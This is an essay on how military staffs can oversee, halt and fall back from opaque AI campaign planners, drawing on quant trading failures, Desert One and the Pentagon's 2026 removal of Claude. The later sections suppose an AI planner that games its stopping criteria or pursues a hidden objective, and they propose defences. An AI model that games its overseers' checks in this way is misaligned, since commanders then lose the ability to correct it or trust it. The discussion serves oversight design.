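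The best-known example is Renaissance Technologies, a company founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. It hires mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists, almost none of whom have worked in finance. In Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023), Brown describes a principle of "no interference" and says the firm's only expertise is in mathematical modelling: "We don't know any economics." On rare occasions, though, its managers cut back because they think the model underestimates some danger in the world.

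The firm evidently doesn't need an economic argument before it trades, though Brown does not say that every trade is a mystery, and he had good commercial reasons to reveal little. Bloomberg reported in 2007 that such funds search enormous amounts of data for correlations that predict, for example, whether a palladium contract will rise or fall.

A firm can use a strategy it cannot explain if it trades often enough to test whether the strategy works. Suppose a signal is right 51 percent of the time. After 100 trades, nobody could distinguish it from a coin toss. After 100,000 independent trades, it should have been right about 51,000 times, while a fair coin has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads 50,500 or more times. Knowing why the signal works would still be useful, because it might help traders predict when it will stop working.

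### The best of a thousand worthless strategies

A firm that searches for patterns in past data will also find false ones. A strategy is overfitted when it matches that data so closely that it reflects coincidences that will not recur.

Suppose a firm tests 1,000 worthless strategies on last year's prices, and each has an even chance of making money on any of the 250 trading days. A single strategy chosen in advance has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of making money on 150 days or more, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 will do so is about 60 percent. If one does, and the firm looks only at that strategy, it will see an excellent record, even though the strategy will probably make money on only about 125 days the following year.

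The usual remedy is to test the strategy on data that the search did not use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions tests on data left out of a model's development and on data from other periods. Testing on a fresh year of data almost always exposes the lucky strategy. But if the firm also tests all 1,000 strategies on that year and keeps the best one, it is overfitting again.

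An AI planner that searches a simulation can make the same mistake. Suppose it simulates 1,000 campaigns 100 times each, and every campaign has a 50 percent chance of success. By luck alone, the best will probably succeed in about 66 of its 100 runs. The staff should therefore ask how many plans the planner tried before it arrived at the strait plan's 70 percent, and test the chosen plan in a new set of runs. The new result won't be inflated by picking the luckiest of many plans, but it will still reflect any errors in the simulation.

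Good simulated results can also disappear because what was simulated differs from what is used. When Brown joined Renaissance in 1993, its system for trading shares made money in the simulator and consistently lost money in the market. His colleagues relied on reading the code very carefully to check that the live system matched the simulated one. Brown thought this caused the trouble, because nobody can tell whether a program gives the right answers just by reading it. For the same reason, a military staff could run the orders that units will actually receive through the simulation, in case they differ from the plan that the planner scored.

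### Three bad days in August 2007

Even a strategy that works can lose a great deal of money. In the week of 6 August 2007, several of the most consistently profitable computer-driven share funds suffered losses that, based on their statistics, should almost never happen. Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short an equal value of those that had done better. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply.

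The simulated strategy lost 1.16 percent on Tuesday, 2.83 percent on Wednesday and 2.86 percent on Thursday, then gained 5.92 percent on Friday. Its average daily return had fallen from 0.57 percent in 1998 to 0.13 percent in 2007, and real funds had borrowed to enlarge their positions because such strategies had become less profitable. Khandani and Lo therefore multiplied the results by four to represent a fund whose positions were worth eight times its capital. That fund lost over a quarter of its money in three days and then gained 23.67 percent on Friday.

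Khandani and Lo suspect that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. The sales pushed down prices of shares that similar funds also owned. Those funds lost money, reduced their own positions and pushed prices further. This could have happened to any popular strategy, even one that bought shares with odd serial numbers and sold short those with even ones. Khandani and Lo call this theory tentative, but it fits the rise in the wider American market on Tuesday and Wednesday. Khandani and Lo (2011) later concluded that funds had been reducing their positions since July. They also found that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares temporarily withdrew money, starting on 8 August.

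On Wednesday evening nobody knew that prices would recover on Friday. The table uses Khandani and Lo's figures to compare four choices for the simulated fund. It adds up the daily percentages from Monday and ignores the cost of selling.

| Choice | Week's result with the actual Friday | Week's result if Friday had been as bad as Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | −1.7% | −36.8% |
| Sell half on Wednesday evening | −7.8% | −25.4% |
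| Sell everything on Wednesday evening | −14.0% | −14.0% |
| Sell everything on Thursday evening | −25.4% | −25.4% |

Holding its positions turned out to be the fund's best choice, but at Thursday's rate it would have lost all its money within seven more trading days, and its lenders would have stepped in sooner. Khandani and Lo call the selling "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous." It limited the loss for each fund that sold but made the losses worse for the rest.

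A trading strategy that nobody can explain can resemble a gamble with a 98 percent chance of winning $100,000 and a 2 percent chance of losing $1 million. The average gain is $78,000, and a gambler has an even chance of winning 34 times in a row. Those wins would look the same as the record of someone who risked nothing. An AI planner's track record could hide rare disasters in the same way, so a commander should ask what happens in the worst 2 percent of simulated campaigns as well as how many succeed.

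### How Renaissance decided

That week, Renaissance's managers had to decide whether to follow their model or act on their fear. Brown recalls returning from a holiday to meet with senior manager Robert Mercer, Simons and the head of risk control. Simons and the head of risk control wanted to cut positions, and Mercer did not object. Brown argued for keeping them or even adding more. He lost three to one but persuaded the others to cut more slowly, and prices then came "roaring back".

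Brown told this story 16 years later, and it makes him look good. Two reports from the time support the outline but don't confirm who argued for what. Burton reported in *Renaissance Technologies Hedge Fund Declines 8.7% in August* that Simons wrote to investors on 9 August that a wave of selling by similar funds had caught the firm's fund for outside investors. Bloomberg reported that Medallion, the firm's fund for Simons and employees, still gained 3.9 percent in August.

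Brown's confidence in the model was not strong evidence that it was right. In March 2000 the head of risk control had worried about the size of the firm's positions in internet companies, and Brown had told him that the computer knew what it was doing. Heavy losses followed, and Brown offered to resign. The head of risk control's advice in 2007 was not strong evidence either, because, as Brown told Goldman Sachs, people in that job are paid to prevent losses and so always want to cut back.

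Brown was persuaded because the model was predicting larger gains than he had ever seen. That is weaker evidence than it sounds. Khandani and Lo point out that their simulated strategy tends to bet more after big losses because it expects prices to bounce back. If Renaissance's model worked similarly, its predicted gains would have grown whether or not it was still right. Better evidence came from outside the model. The wider market was calm, and funds with similar holdings were also losing money. A commander whose AI planner grows more confident after a setback should likewise look for evidence from outside the planner.

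Brown says that the firm learned to keep enough in reserve "to just hang on". This advice also suits military forces. A force with spare tankers and escorts can survive a bad week while its staff finds out what caused it. If it has already committed everything, it may have to decide what to do before the staff knows the cause.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a software fault cost Knight Capital, a large American broker, more than $460 million. The fault had an ordinary explanation, but nobody at the firm found it in time. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, investigated and published its findings as *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

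Knight had been installing new code on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the code that tracked when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. So when customers' orders reached the missed server, it kept sending orders to exchanges even after the customers' orders had been filled.

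Knight Capital's system made four million trades in 45 minutes from 212 customer orders. An internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the software that sent the orders. The monitoring screen did not show limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

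Knight's engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began to run the old function too. When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

A staff could easily make a similar repair to the strait plan. If minesweeping fell behind, officers might move two escorts to protect the minesweepers, without knowing that another part of the plan depended on those escorts. They would do better to ask the planner for a new plan, or to pause that part of the operation if the ships could wait safely.

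### Limits outside the strategy

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, almost two years before Knight's loss. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders exceeding preset financial limits and orders that look like mistakes, such as duplicates. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. Applying the controls does not require knowing why a trade should make money, so they can work for strategies that nobody understands.

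Knight had reviewed its controls mainly by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended. Nobody considered what would happen if the software that sent the orders malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without checking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

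A kill switch immediately disconnects a trading system from the market. The SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt the faulty system and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Some firms make the switch automatic, so that a strategy stops when its losses pass a limit. But in August 2007, limits that protected individual funds also made many of them sell at the same time.

A force could put similar limits on the strait plan. A separate program that the planner could not alter would compare each day's orders with the plan the commander had approved. It might refuse any order that brought more than eight ships within range of the coast at once or used more than a third of the force's missiles in a week. The limits should restrict how much the force risks but leave the planner free to choose unusual moves. A ban on giving up bases, for example, would rule out the strait plan's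 most distinctive idea before anyone had considered it.

### What bank regulators ask for

American bank regulators issued guidance in 2011 on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it in April 2026. The new guidance keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", a critical review by experts who are independent of the developers and influential enough to get the model changed. A military reviewer who could find the flaw in a plan but could not get the commander to listen would not meet this standard.

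The guidance doesn't require a theory for every model. Where evaluating one is impractical, a bank may compare the model with others or use tools that help people interpret it. The bank should also compare the model's outputs with actual results and watch for several models that depend on the same data or assumptions. It should normally validate a model before using it. If an urgent need prevents this, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Commanders often have urgent needs, so they would probably rely on that exception much more than banks do.

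The guidance has limited force, since regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, so it would not cover a bank's use of something like the AI planner. The OCC, which regulates national banks, said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had spent the year leaving agentic AI out of their guidance. A separate OCC framework (2026) sets out how bank examiners should evaluate what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, and covers human control, testing and independent challenge.

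### Where a campaign differs

A fund that trades daily gets about 250 days of results a year, often from thousands of trades, while wars are too rare to test a planner that way. The fund can also start with 1 percent of its money and add more if the strategy works. The force in the strait plan cannot start small in this way, because it must either give up the airfield or keep it.

Traders can usually sell, even if the price is poor. Khandani and Lo think prices recovered quickly in August 2007 largely because the funds held exchange-traded shares, so other investors could see what was happening and buy. A commander cannot buy back the island after day 12, and ships halfway through a minefield may be unable to turn round. An enemy would also study the force's limits. If he learned that the campaign would stop automatically after the loss of three ships, he might concentrate everything on sinking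 three.

A fund measures success in money, and its investors can decide how much they are willing to lose. Khandani and Lo write that if managers, investors and lenders all knew the risks and accepted them, the losses were "merely the cost of doing business", but the island's inhabitants have not accepted the risks of the plan. Using a kill switch during a military campaign can also lead to deaths. If the commander halts the strait plan on day 30, the crews already in the strait may lose their air cover, and people who depend on food shipments through it may go hungry. If the commander lets a failing plan continue, more crews may die for nothing.

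## When should a commander stop executing the plan?

Military doctrine gives planners a way to prepare in advance for the choice between halting and continuing. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) has planners question their own design in each phase, asking "what if?" to develop branches and "what's next?" to develop sequels. Each decision point leads to a branch or a sequel, and the staff links it to the information the commander will need by then.

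The staff can set this out in a table called a decision support matrix. It lists the earliest and latest time for each decision, what intelligence officers must find out, and what the force must know about itself. In NATO's example, the commander should move to another supply base if the threat of a ground attack has disrupted the main base for more than two weeks, the other base is ready, local troops can guard it, and the commander has the authority.

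Planners find many decision points in war games by noting, after each round of action, reaction and counter-action, where the commander would have had to choose. Once the operation begins, the staff assesses progress with two kinds of measure. Measures of performance show whether the force did what it planned, such as leaving an island on time. Measures of effectiveness show whether this had the intended effect.

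All of this normally depends on somebody knowing why the plan should work. Under the staff's own plan for the strait, fighters on the island protect the minesweepers, so an officer can see that three days without a runway would call for a branch. Nobody can work this out for the AI plan. If the enemy occupies the island's harbour but ignores the airfield, the staff cannot tell whether that is a setback, an opportunity or irrelevant. They can check that the evacuation finished on day 12, but they cannot check whether it had the right effect unless the planner has forecast what the effect would be.

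### Grounds for halting an opaque plan

A commander who cannot understand the reasons for a plan can check its stated forecasts instead. Several wrong forecasts are a reason to stop, even if nobody knows what went wrong.

A commander can set a limit on losses without understanding the plan. The best limit is the most the force can lose and still be able to switch to a fallback plan that humans understand. If the force has 20 escorts, the fallback plan needs 14, and two might be lost during the switch, the limit is four. NATO uses the term "culmination point" for the time and place at which a force can no longer continue its operation. A force following an opaque plan has to stop well before that point, while it can still switch to another plan.

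An order that breaches a standing limit is a narrower problem. If the limit is eight ships within range of the coast and the planner orders nine, software can block that order while the rest of the campaign continues. The commander then needs to find out whether the ninth ship was a mistake or part of the plan from the start. If it was part of the plan, the commander approved a different plan from the one the planner was following, and should review the whole plan.

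New facts are harder to deal with, because a staff that doesn't know the plan's rationale can't tell which facts matter. A change of government in a neutral country might make no difference, or it might ruin the plan. The staff should therefore give the planner each day's reports and have it plan again from the current position. If next week's orders change, that may be a reason to pause. But the orders may vary between runs even when the facts don't, so the staff should first run the planner several times on the old facts. If the orders change in one run out of three, another change after a news report is only weak evidence that the news matters.

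The staff can also find the steps that the force cannot undo by asking, for every order, how long it would take to reverse and what forces that would need. The commander often has to decide before the step itself. The withdrawal is on day 12, but if engineers start shipping out the airfield's fuel on day 10 and would need a week to replace it, the commander has to decide by day 10 whether to go ahead.

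For the strait plan, the matrix might look like this:

| Decision | Decide by | Needed to go on | Branch otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the island | Day 10 | Ships stayed protected in a three-day trial without aircraft from the island, and new photographs still show about 12 launchers | Stay, and switch to the best plan that holds the airfield |
| Send minesweepers within range of the coast | Day 20 | At least four launchers are on the island, and at least one has fired | Keep the minesweepers out of range for up to five days and search for the launchers |
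| Continue the campaign | Day 30 | At least one of three forecasts has come true: launchers on the island, half the channel cleared, enemy fuel stocks falling | Switch to the fallback plan |
| Send the first convoy into the channel | Day 42 | At least two of four forecasts have come true (the fourth is that a neutral port stays open), and enough escorts remain to bring the convoy back | Hold the convoy outside and switch to the fallback plan |
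| Respond to an alarm | Any day, within six hours | Losses are below the ceiling, no order has breached a limit, and no new fact has changed next week's orders | Pause the affected part of the operation and review the plan |

### Desert One

On 24 April 1980, American forces set out to rescue hostages in Tehran. The *After Action Report* on the mission, from the records of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes eight helicopters taking off from the aircraft carrier Nimitz for Desert One, a refuelling site in the Iranian desert. The planners had decided in advance that the mission needed at least six working helicopters there to continue.

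One crew landed on the way with signs of a failing rotor blade, which automatically ended their part in the mission. Another pilot lost several instruments in a dust cloud and turned back. A third helicopter reached the site with a hydraulic fault that nobody could repair in time, leaving five usable. The officer in charge there reported this to the task force commander, who told Washington he intended to stop. President Carter agreed.

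The halt criterion worked. Many people must have wanted to go on after five and a half months of planning and training, but anyone could count five helicopters. No enemy had attacked the force, but as it prepared to leave, a helicopter moving aside to let another refuel hit a refuelling aircraft. Eight crew members died in the fire.

In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), a group of senior officers thought the decision to launch the mission was justified, but that more helicopters would have improved its chances. Suppose each helicopter independently has a 20 percent chance of dropping out. If eight set off, there is about a 20 percent chance that fewer than six will be left, compared with 3 percent if ten set off. The real gain would have been smaller, because a dust cloud can disable several helicopters at once. A commander who sets a minimum should still decide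 at the same time how many spares to bring.

The reviewers also criticised the lack of a full rehearsal, which they thought would probably have exposed weaknesses in command. A rehearsal of the strait plan should include stopping it. Each branch in the matrix needs written orders specifying which ships leave first, who protects them and where they refuel.

### What stopping costs

Stopping the strait plan on day 25 would leave the force worse off than never starting it. The force would have lost the airfield without gaining whatever the withdrawal was meant to achieve, and its fighters would still need four tanker flights a day to reach the strait from the mainland.

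Suppose an open strait is worth 100 and a closed one 0, and let *q* be the commander's confidence that the AI plan is sound. The plan's chance of success is still 70 percent if it is sound and 20 percent if not, so its expected value is 20 + 50*q*. Before the withdrawal, the staff's own plan is worth 50, so the AI plan is better only if *q* is above 0.6. After the withdrawal, suppose the fallback plan has a 35 percent chance of success and switching to it loses ships and time worth 5. Switching is then worth 30, so continuing with the AI plan is better as long as *q* is above 0.2.

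Under the matrix, the campaign can therefore continue if two of the three forecasts have missed on day 30. If *q* started at 0.7 and these forecasts are as informative as the four milestones considered earlier, *q* is still about 0.34 after two misses. After three misses it is 0.08, and the force should switch.

The commander could also pause. NATO recommends planning operations with as few pauses as possible, because the enemy can also use the time to rest and reinforce. Suppose a five-day pause subtracts 4 points, whatever the commander does next. The table compares a pause in which the commander learns for certain whether the plan is sound with one in which the commander learns only whether another ordinary forecast has come true.

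| Confidence in the plan | Continue | Switch | Pause for a certain answer | Pause for one more forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 55 | 30 | 54 | 51 |
| 30% | 35 | 30 | 38 | 33 |
| 15% | 27 | 30 | 32 | 27 |

Pausing is best in the lower two rows, but only if it will settle the question. A commander who halts because everyone is uneasy, with no particular observation to wait for, loses the 4 points and gains nothing. The search for the missing launchers after day 20 might justify a pause, because finding most of them still on the coast would nearly settle whether the withdrawal had worked.

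These figures apply only if an unsound plan is merely a poor one. If the evidence suggests that the planner has a hidden objective, 20 is too high a value for an unsound plan, because the planner might be leading the fleet into a disaster much worse than a closed strait. The calculation also does not apply to an unlawful attack, which the commander must cancel however much that harms the campaign.

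A better fallback plan makes it easier both to start the AI plan and to abandon it. Suppose the staff keeps a fallback ready that has a 45 percent chance of success even without the airfield, and changing over to it subtracts only 3 from its value. Switching is then worth 42, and the commander should abandon the AI plan once *q* falls below 0.44.

Now suppose the commander is certain to know by day 20 whether the AI plan is sound. Starting it is then worth 70*q* + 42(1 − *q*), which is more than the staff's 50 if *q* is above 0.29. With the poorer fallback plan, *q* would have to be above 0.5. A force that can recover well from a bad plan therefore has more reason to try a strange one.

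### Would the criteria stop the best plans?

A surprising plan is likely to look bad for a while, so fixed criteria could lead a commander to stop it too early and lose the advantage that made it worth trying. Officers watching AlphaGo play move 37 might well have halted the game. This risk is smaller for the strait plan because its criteria depend mostly on the planner's own forecasts, not on how the campaign looks to the staff, so the planned loss of the airfield doesn't count against it.

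Some sound plans will still fail the test. Stopping the campaign after three misses in four would halt very few sound plans, but it would catch only about half of the unsound ones. Stopping after two misses would catch 82 percent of the unsound plans but also halt 18 percent of the sound ones. Each added criterion also makes a false alarm more likely. If a sound plan has a 5 percent chance of triggering each of five independent criteria, it has a 23 percent chance of triggering at least one. Most criteria should therefore lead to a review, and only a few to a halt.

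The loss ceiling could stop a plan that accepts heavy losses early to win later. The planner should forecast those losses before the campaign starts, so that the commander can raise the ceiling or reject the plan. Raising the ceiling may leave too few ships for the fallback plan, and the commander should weigh that risk before deciding.

### An enemy who knows the criteria

An enemy who learned the criteria for stopping could try to trigger them. He might keep his launchers off the island so that the day-20 forecast fails. If the plan works by drawing launchers away from the strait, then the plan really is failing, because the launchers are still on the coast. The danger comes from signs unrelated to how the plan works, because the enemy could use them to trigger a stop while the plan is succeeding. The staff can't be sure which signs are unrelated, because they don't know how the plan works.

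A commander can make the stopping conditions harder to exploit by keeping them secret and by requiring several signs that would each take the enemy some effort to fake. The enemy also gains less if meeting the conditions triggers a review instead of an automatic halt. If he sinks two ships to push losses over the limit, the staff can keep the minesweepers working out of his range while they decide whether the plan is faulty or the enemy is only trying to stop it.

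### Commanders who ignore their own rules

A commander who has given up an airfield may carry on because stopping would mean admitting that the loss was for nothing. This sunk-cost fallacy is easy to confuse with a sound reason for continuing, which is that the alternatives have become worse. For that reason, a commander with 40 percent confidence should refuse to leave the island on day 10 but, having left it, should keep going on day 13. To tell the two motives apart, the commander can ask what an officer who arrived that morning, with the same ships in the same places, would choose.

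Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, also makes a commander less likely to stop. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) recommends training officers in simulated planning exercises with compulsory periods of reflection to reduce this bias. The training may teach officers to notice the bias, but an officer who reflects on an opaque plan during a campaign still cannot examine the planner's reasons, and may defer to it again.

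The criteria should therefore leave little to interpret. After General Nivelle failed to break through, he could still point to prisoners and captured ground as progress. The Desert One mission required six working helicopters, and nobody could dispute that only five were left. It also helps to make stopping the default. The convoy would stay outside the channel on day 42 unless the commander signed a new order and gave written reasons for overriding any criterion the plan had failed.

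### A planner that plans around the criteria

If a planner can predict what will halt its plan, it may arrange the campaign to avoid a halt. It could make forecasts that are easy to meet, or keep losses just under the limit that would trigger a halt until the last check and take the worst risks afterward. It could also schedule an irreversible step early, making a switch to another plan so unattractive that the commander will continue even with little confidence in the current one. Training that rewarded completed campaigns could produce this behavior even if the planner had no hidden objective.

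The planner needs some of the stopping criteria to write a usable plan. The commander should give it the limits, such as the number of escorts the force must keep, but withhold the tests, such as which forecasts will count and how many misses will stop the campaign. The planner might still infer the tests, especially if it has planned for the same headquarters before.

The staff can check for the early point of no return by estimating, for each day of the plan, what switching to the fallback plan would be worth. In the strait plan, that value drops from 50 to 30 on day 12, before the enemy's actions could confirm or refute the forecast about the launchers. The staff could ask for the best plan that keeps the value above 45 until day 25. If the planner's estimate for that plan is 68 percent instead of 70, the commander would give up two percentage points in exchange for nearly two more weeks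 to find out whether the planner is right.

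## How can a force keep the ability to plan without the AI?

If a commander abandons an AI plan, or an enemy cuts the link to the AI, the force still needs orders for the next morning. It needs a fallback plan that is ready to use and a staff that can write the next plan once the enemy has reacted. It needs both because officers who inherited a good fallback plan may be unable to revise it, and excellent planners who have prepared nothing may need a week to write one.

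### A fallback plan goes out of date

Suppose the staff writes a fallback for the strait plan on day 1, when fighters fly from the island airfield and their fuel is stored beside the runway. The force leaves the island on day 12. By day 20 its fighters fly from the mainland and depend on tankers, and there may be enemy missile launchers on the island. The fallback is useless by then, although nobody has made a mistake.

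A stale fallback also undermines the halt criteria. In the earlier example, switching to the fallback was worth 30 points and continuing with an unsound AI plan was worth 20. If neglect lowers the fallback's chance of success from 35 to 20 percent, switching is worth only 15 points, so the commander should continue with the AI plan even though everyone knows it is unsound.

The staff has to keep revising the fallback plan. The orders in an opaque plan are still readable, so if a revision takes three days, officers who start on day 17 can look up where the ships should be on day 20 and plan from there. They should finish a new version before each decision point and start another after any serious loss.

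Officers should revise the fallback plan themselves, perhaps with simple software to calculate fuel and timings. The AI planner could revise it in seconds, but the staff might not understand the result, and a planner with a hidden objective could spoil the fallback as well as the main plan. Doing the work themselves is slow, but it gives officers practice at planning a real campaign.

### How skills fade

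Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial operators, described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they think people do it badly, then leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators lose skill without practice, yet they need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge noted that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned to run them by hand, but later generations would not have. Her paper is an argument and doesn't measure how fast skills fade.

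Studies of airline pilots have measured how well skills hold up under automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) found that the way pilots handled the controls was related to how much they had flown by hand very recently. Neither study followed the same pilots for years, so other differences between the pilots may explain part of the results. The first study is still discouraging for campaign planning, which is almost all mental work.

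*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' performance before and after four Polish centres began using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

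The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The centres also did many more examinations in the second period, 1,382 in all, so the doctors may have been hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of cases, below their earlier rate without it. That suggests the workload or the patients had changed too. Lost skill may explain some of the six-point fall, but probably not all of it.

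People who start out with AI may never learn to plan without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 percent and those without it averaged 67 percent. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who mainly had it write the code. A quiz straight after a short task is weak evidence of how skills develop over a career, but a lieutenant who joins a staff that already has an AI planner will, like these programmers, be learning new work with an AI available to do it.

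Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) make the same argument about commanders in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. They think commanders' judgment develops through practice and erodes with reliance on AI. They cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time even when these were wrong. This is evidence of deference rather than loss of skill, since an officer who defers to an AI planner might still plan competently without it. There seems to be no public study of how well a military staff plans by hand after a year of working with an AI planner.

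### Steering by the stars

The US Navy has revived a skill that a machine had replaced. In 2006, the Naval Academy stopped requiring celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. GPS was easier and far more accurate. The academy brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack GPS.

A human fallback plan can be worse than the AI plan, as long as it keeps the force safe and still useful. Similarly, a navigator with a sextant can usually fix a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is accurate enough to cross an ocean, though not to get through a minefield.

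Celestial navigation was fairly easy to revive because merchant officers had never stopped learning it, the method was in textbooks, and midshipmen could check their answers against GPS within a minute. Campaign planning is harder to relearn because nobody can look up the right answer, and much of the skill is unwritten knowledge held by officers who will retire.

### Losing Claude during a war

In 2026 the American military had to give up Claude, its main AI model, during the war on Iran. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that Claude was then the only model in the military's classified systems, and that a senior official conceded replacing it would be massively disruptive. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had become alarmed about this dependence after the January raid on Venezuela, when Anthropic asked whether the operation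 had used Claude. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused to work during the next such operation.

Anthropic wanted the military's use of Claude to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Talks broke down, and on 27 February, the day before the air campaign began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk (Anthropic, *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, 2026). The formal letter arrived on 4 March (Amodei, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, 2026).

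The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the deadline moved from 27 August to 2 September and then, after a second memo, to 29 September. CBS News reports that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. The first memo, quoted in Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), allowed units to apply for exemptions for critical work only where "no viable alternative exists".

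Users did not find it easy to give up Claude. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes staff who went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, and others who delayed the change because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. Developers stood to lose the AI agents they had made. Maven, the targeting system, contained prompts and procedures built with Anthropic's software, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. One contractor's chief executive said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, two or three times as long as the phase-out.

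Installing another model was the quick part of replacing Claude at the Pentagon. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the researcher Lauren Kahn worries that automation bias would rise at first. Experienced users had learned where Claude tended to go wrong and would keep checking for those mistakes while the new model made different ones.

Accounts differ on when Claude left Maven:

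- On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).
- On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel said that his service would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).
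- In late May the military still relied heavily on Claude in Maven for operations against Iran (The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026)).
- In September Michael said that Maven had moved to other models "months ago" and that about 90 percent of the whole transition was complete (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).
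- In late October Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, called it "far from clear" that the military had weaned itself off Anthropic's technology.

Most of these statements can be true together if the Marines switched first and Maven followed in the early summer. Toh and Mullins base their doubt largely on press reports from March. Michael's account is more recent, and he was in a position to know. But he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a strong reason to call the change a success.

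He also admitted that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", and said it needed several. A War Department announcement lists agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks, partly to prevent "AI vendor lock". Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok had joined Gemini on the military's general AI portal by the end of August.

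Using several suppliers is a sensible way to protect against losing one. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic by two votes to one, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down during an operation. Another supplier's model would help in that case, but not if the enemy cut the network that all the models run on. It also would not keep officers in practice at planning.

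A second AI planner could not simply resume the first one's campaign either. The Star reports that when 25 heavy users of AI tested rival models for the Pentagon, the models gave different answers to the same prompts. A new planner that took over the strait plan on day 20 might recommend retaking the island.

The removal of Claude was also a mild test, because the Pentagon chose the time, kept using the model for months and could grant itself exemptions. A force that lost its AI planner to jamming or a missile might have no notice.

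### Smaller staffs

Some reformers want AI to replace part of the staff. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that large, centralised staffs are too slow and are easy targets for Chinese cyber attacks, jamming and long-range strikes. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), by a scholar and Army reserve officer, says that AI agents would allow smaller, more resilient command posts.

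Richards and Arrington agree that small headquarters can disperse more easily and give off fewer radio signals. But they warn that a small staff may be less able to keep working in a crisis if a network link breaks or a section chief is lost. They would cut the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely keep the part that coordinates and answers for it. They want the Pentagon to try this at one headquarters first.

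Both sides have a point about resilience. A small staff is harder to find and hit, but a large one copes better after it has been hit or its software has stopped. Suppose a headquarters needs three planners when the AI works and six when it doesn't, and each planner has a 20 percent chance of being out of action. With eight planners, the chance of having fewer than three is about 0.1 percent, but the chance of having fewer than six is 20 percent. Ten planners would reduce the second figure to 3 percent. The true risk is higher, since a strike that cuts the link to the AI may also kill several officers.

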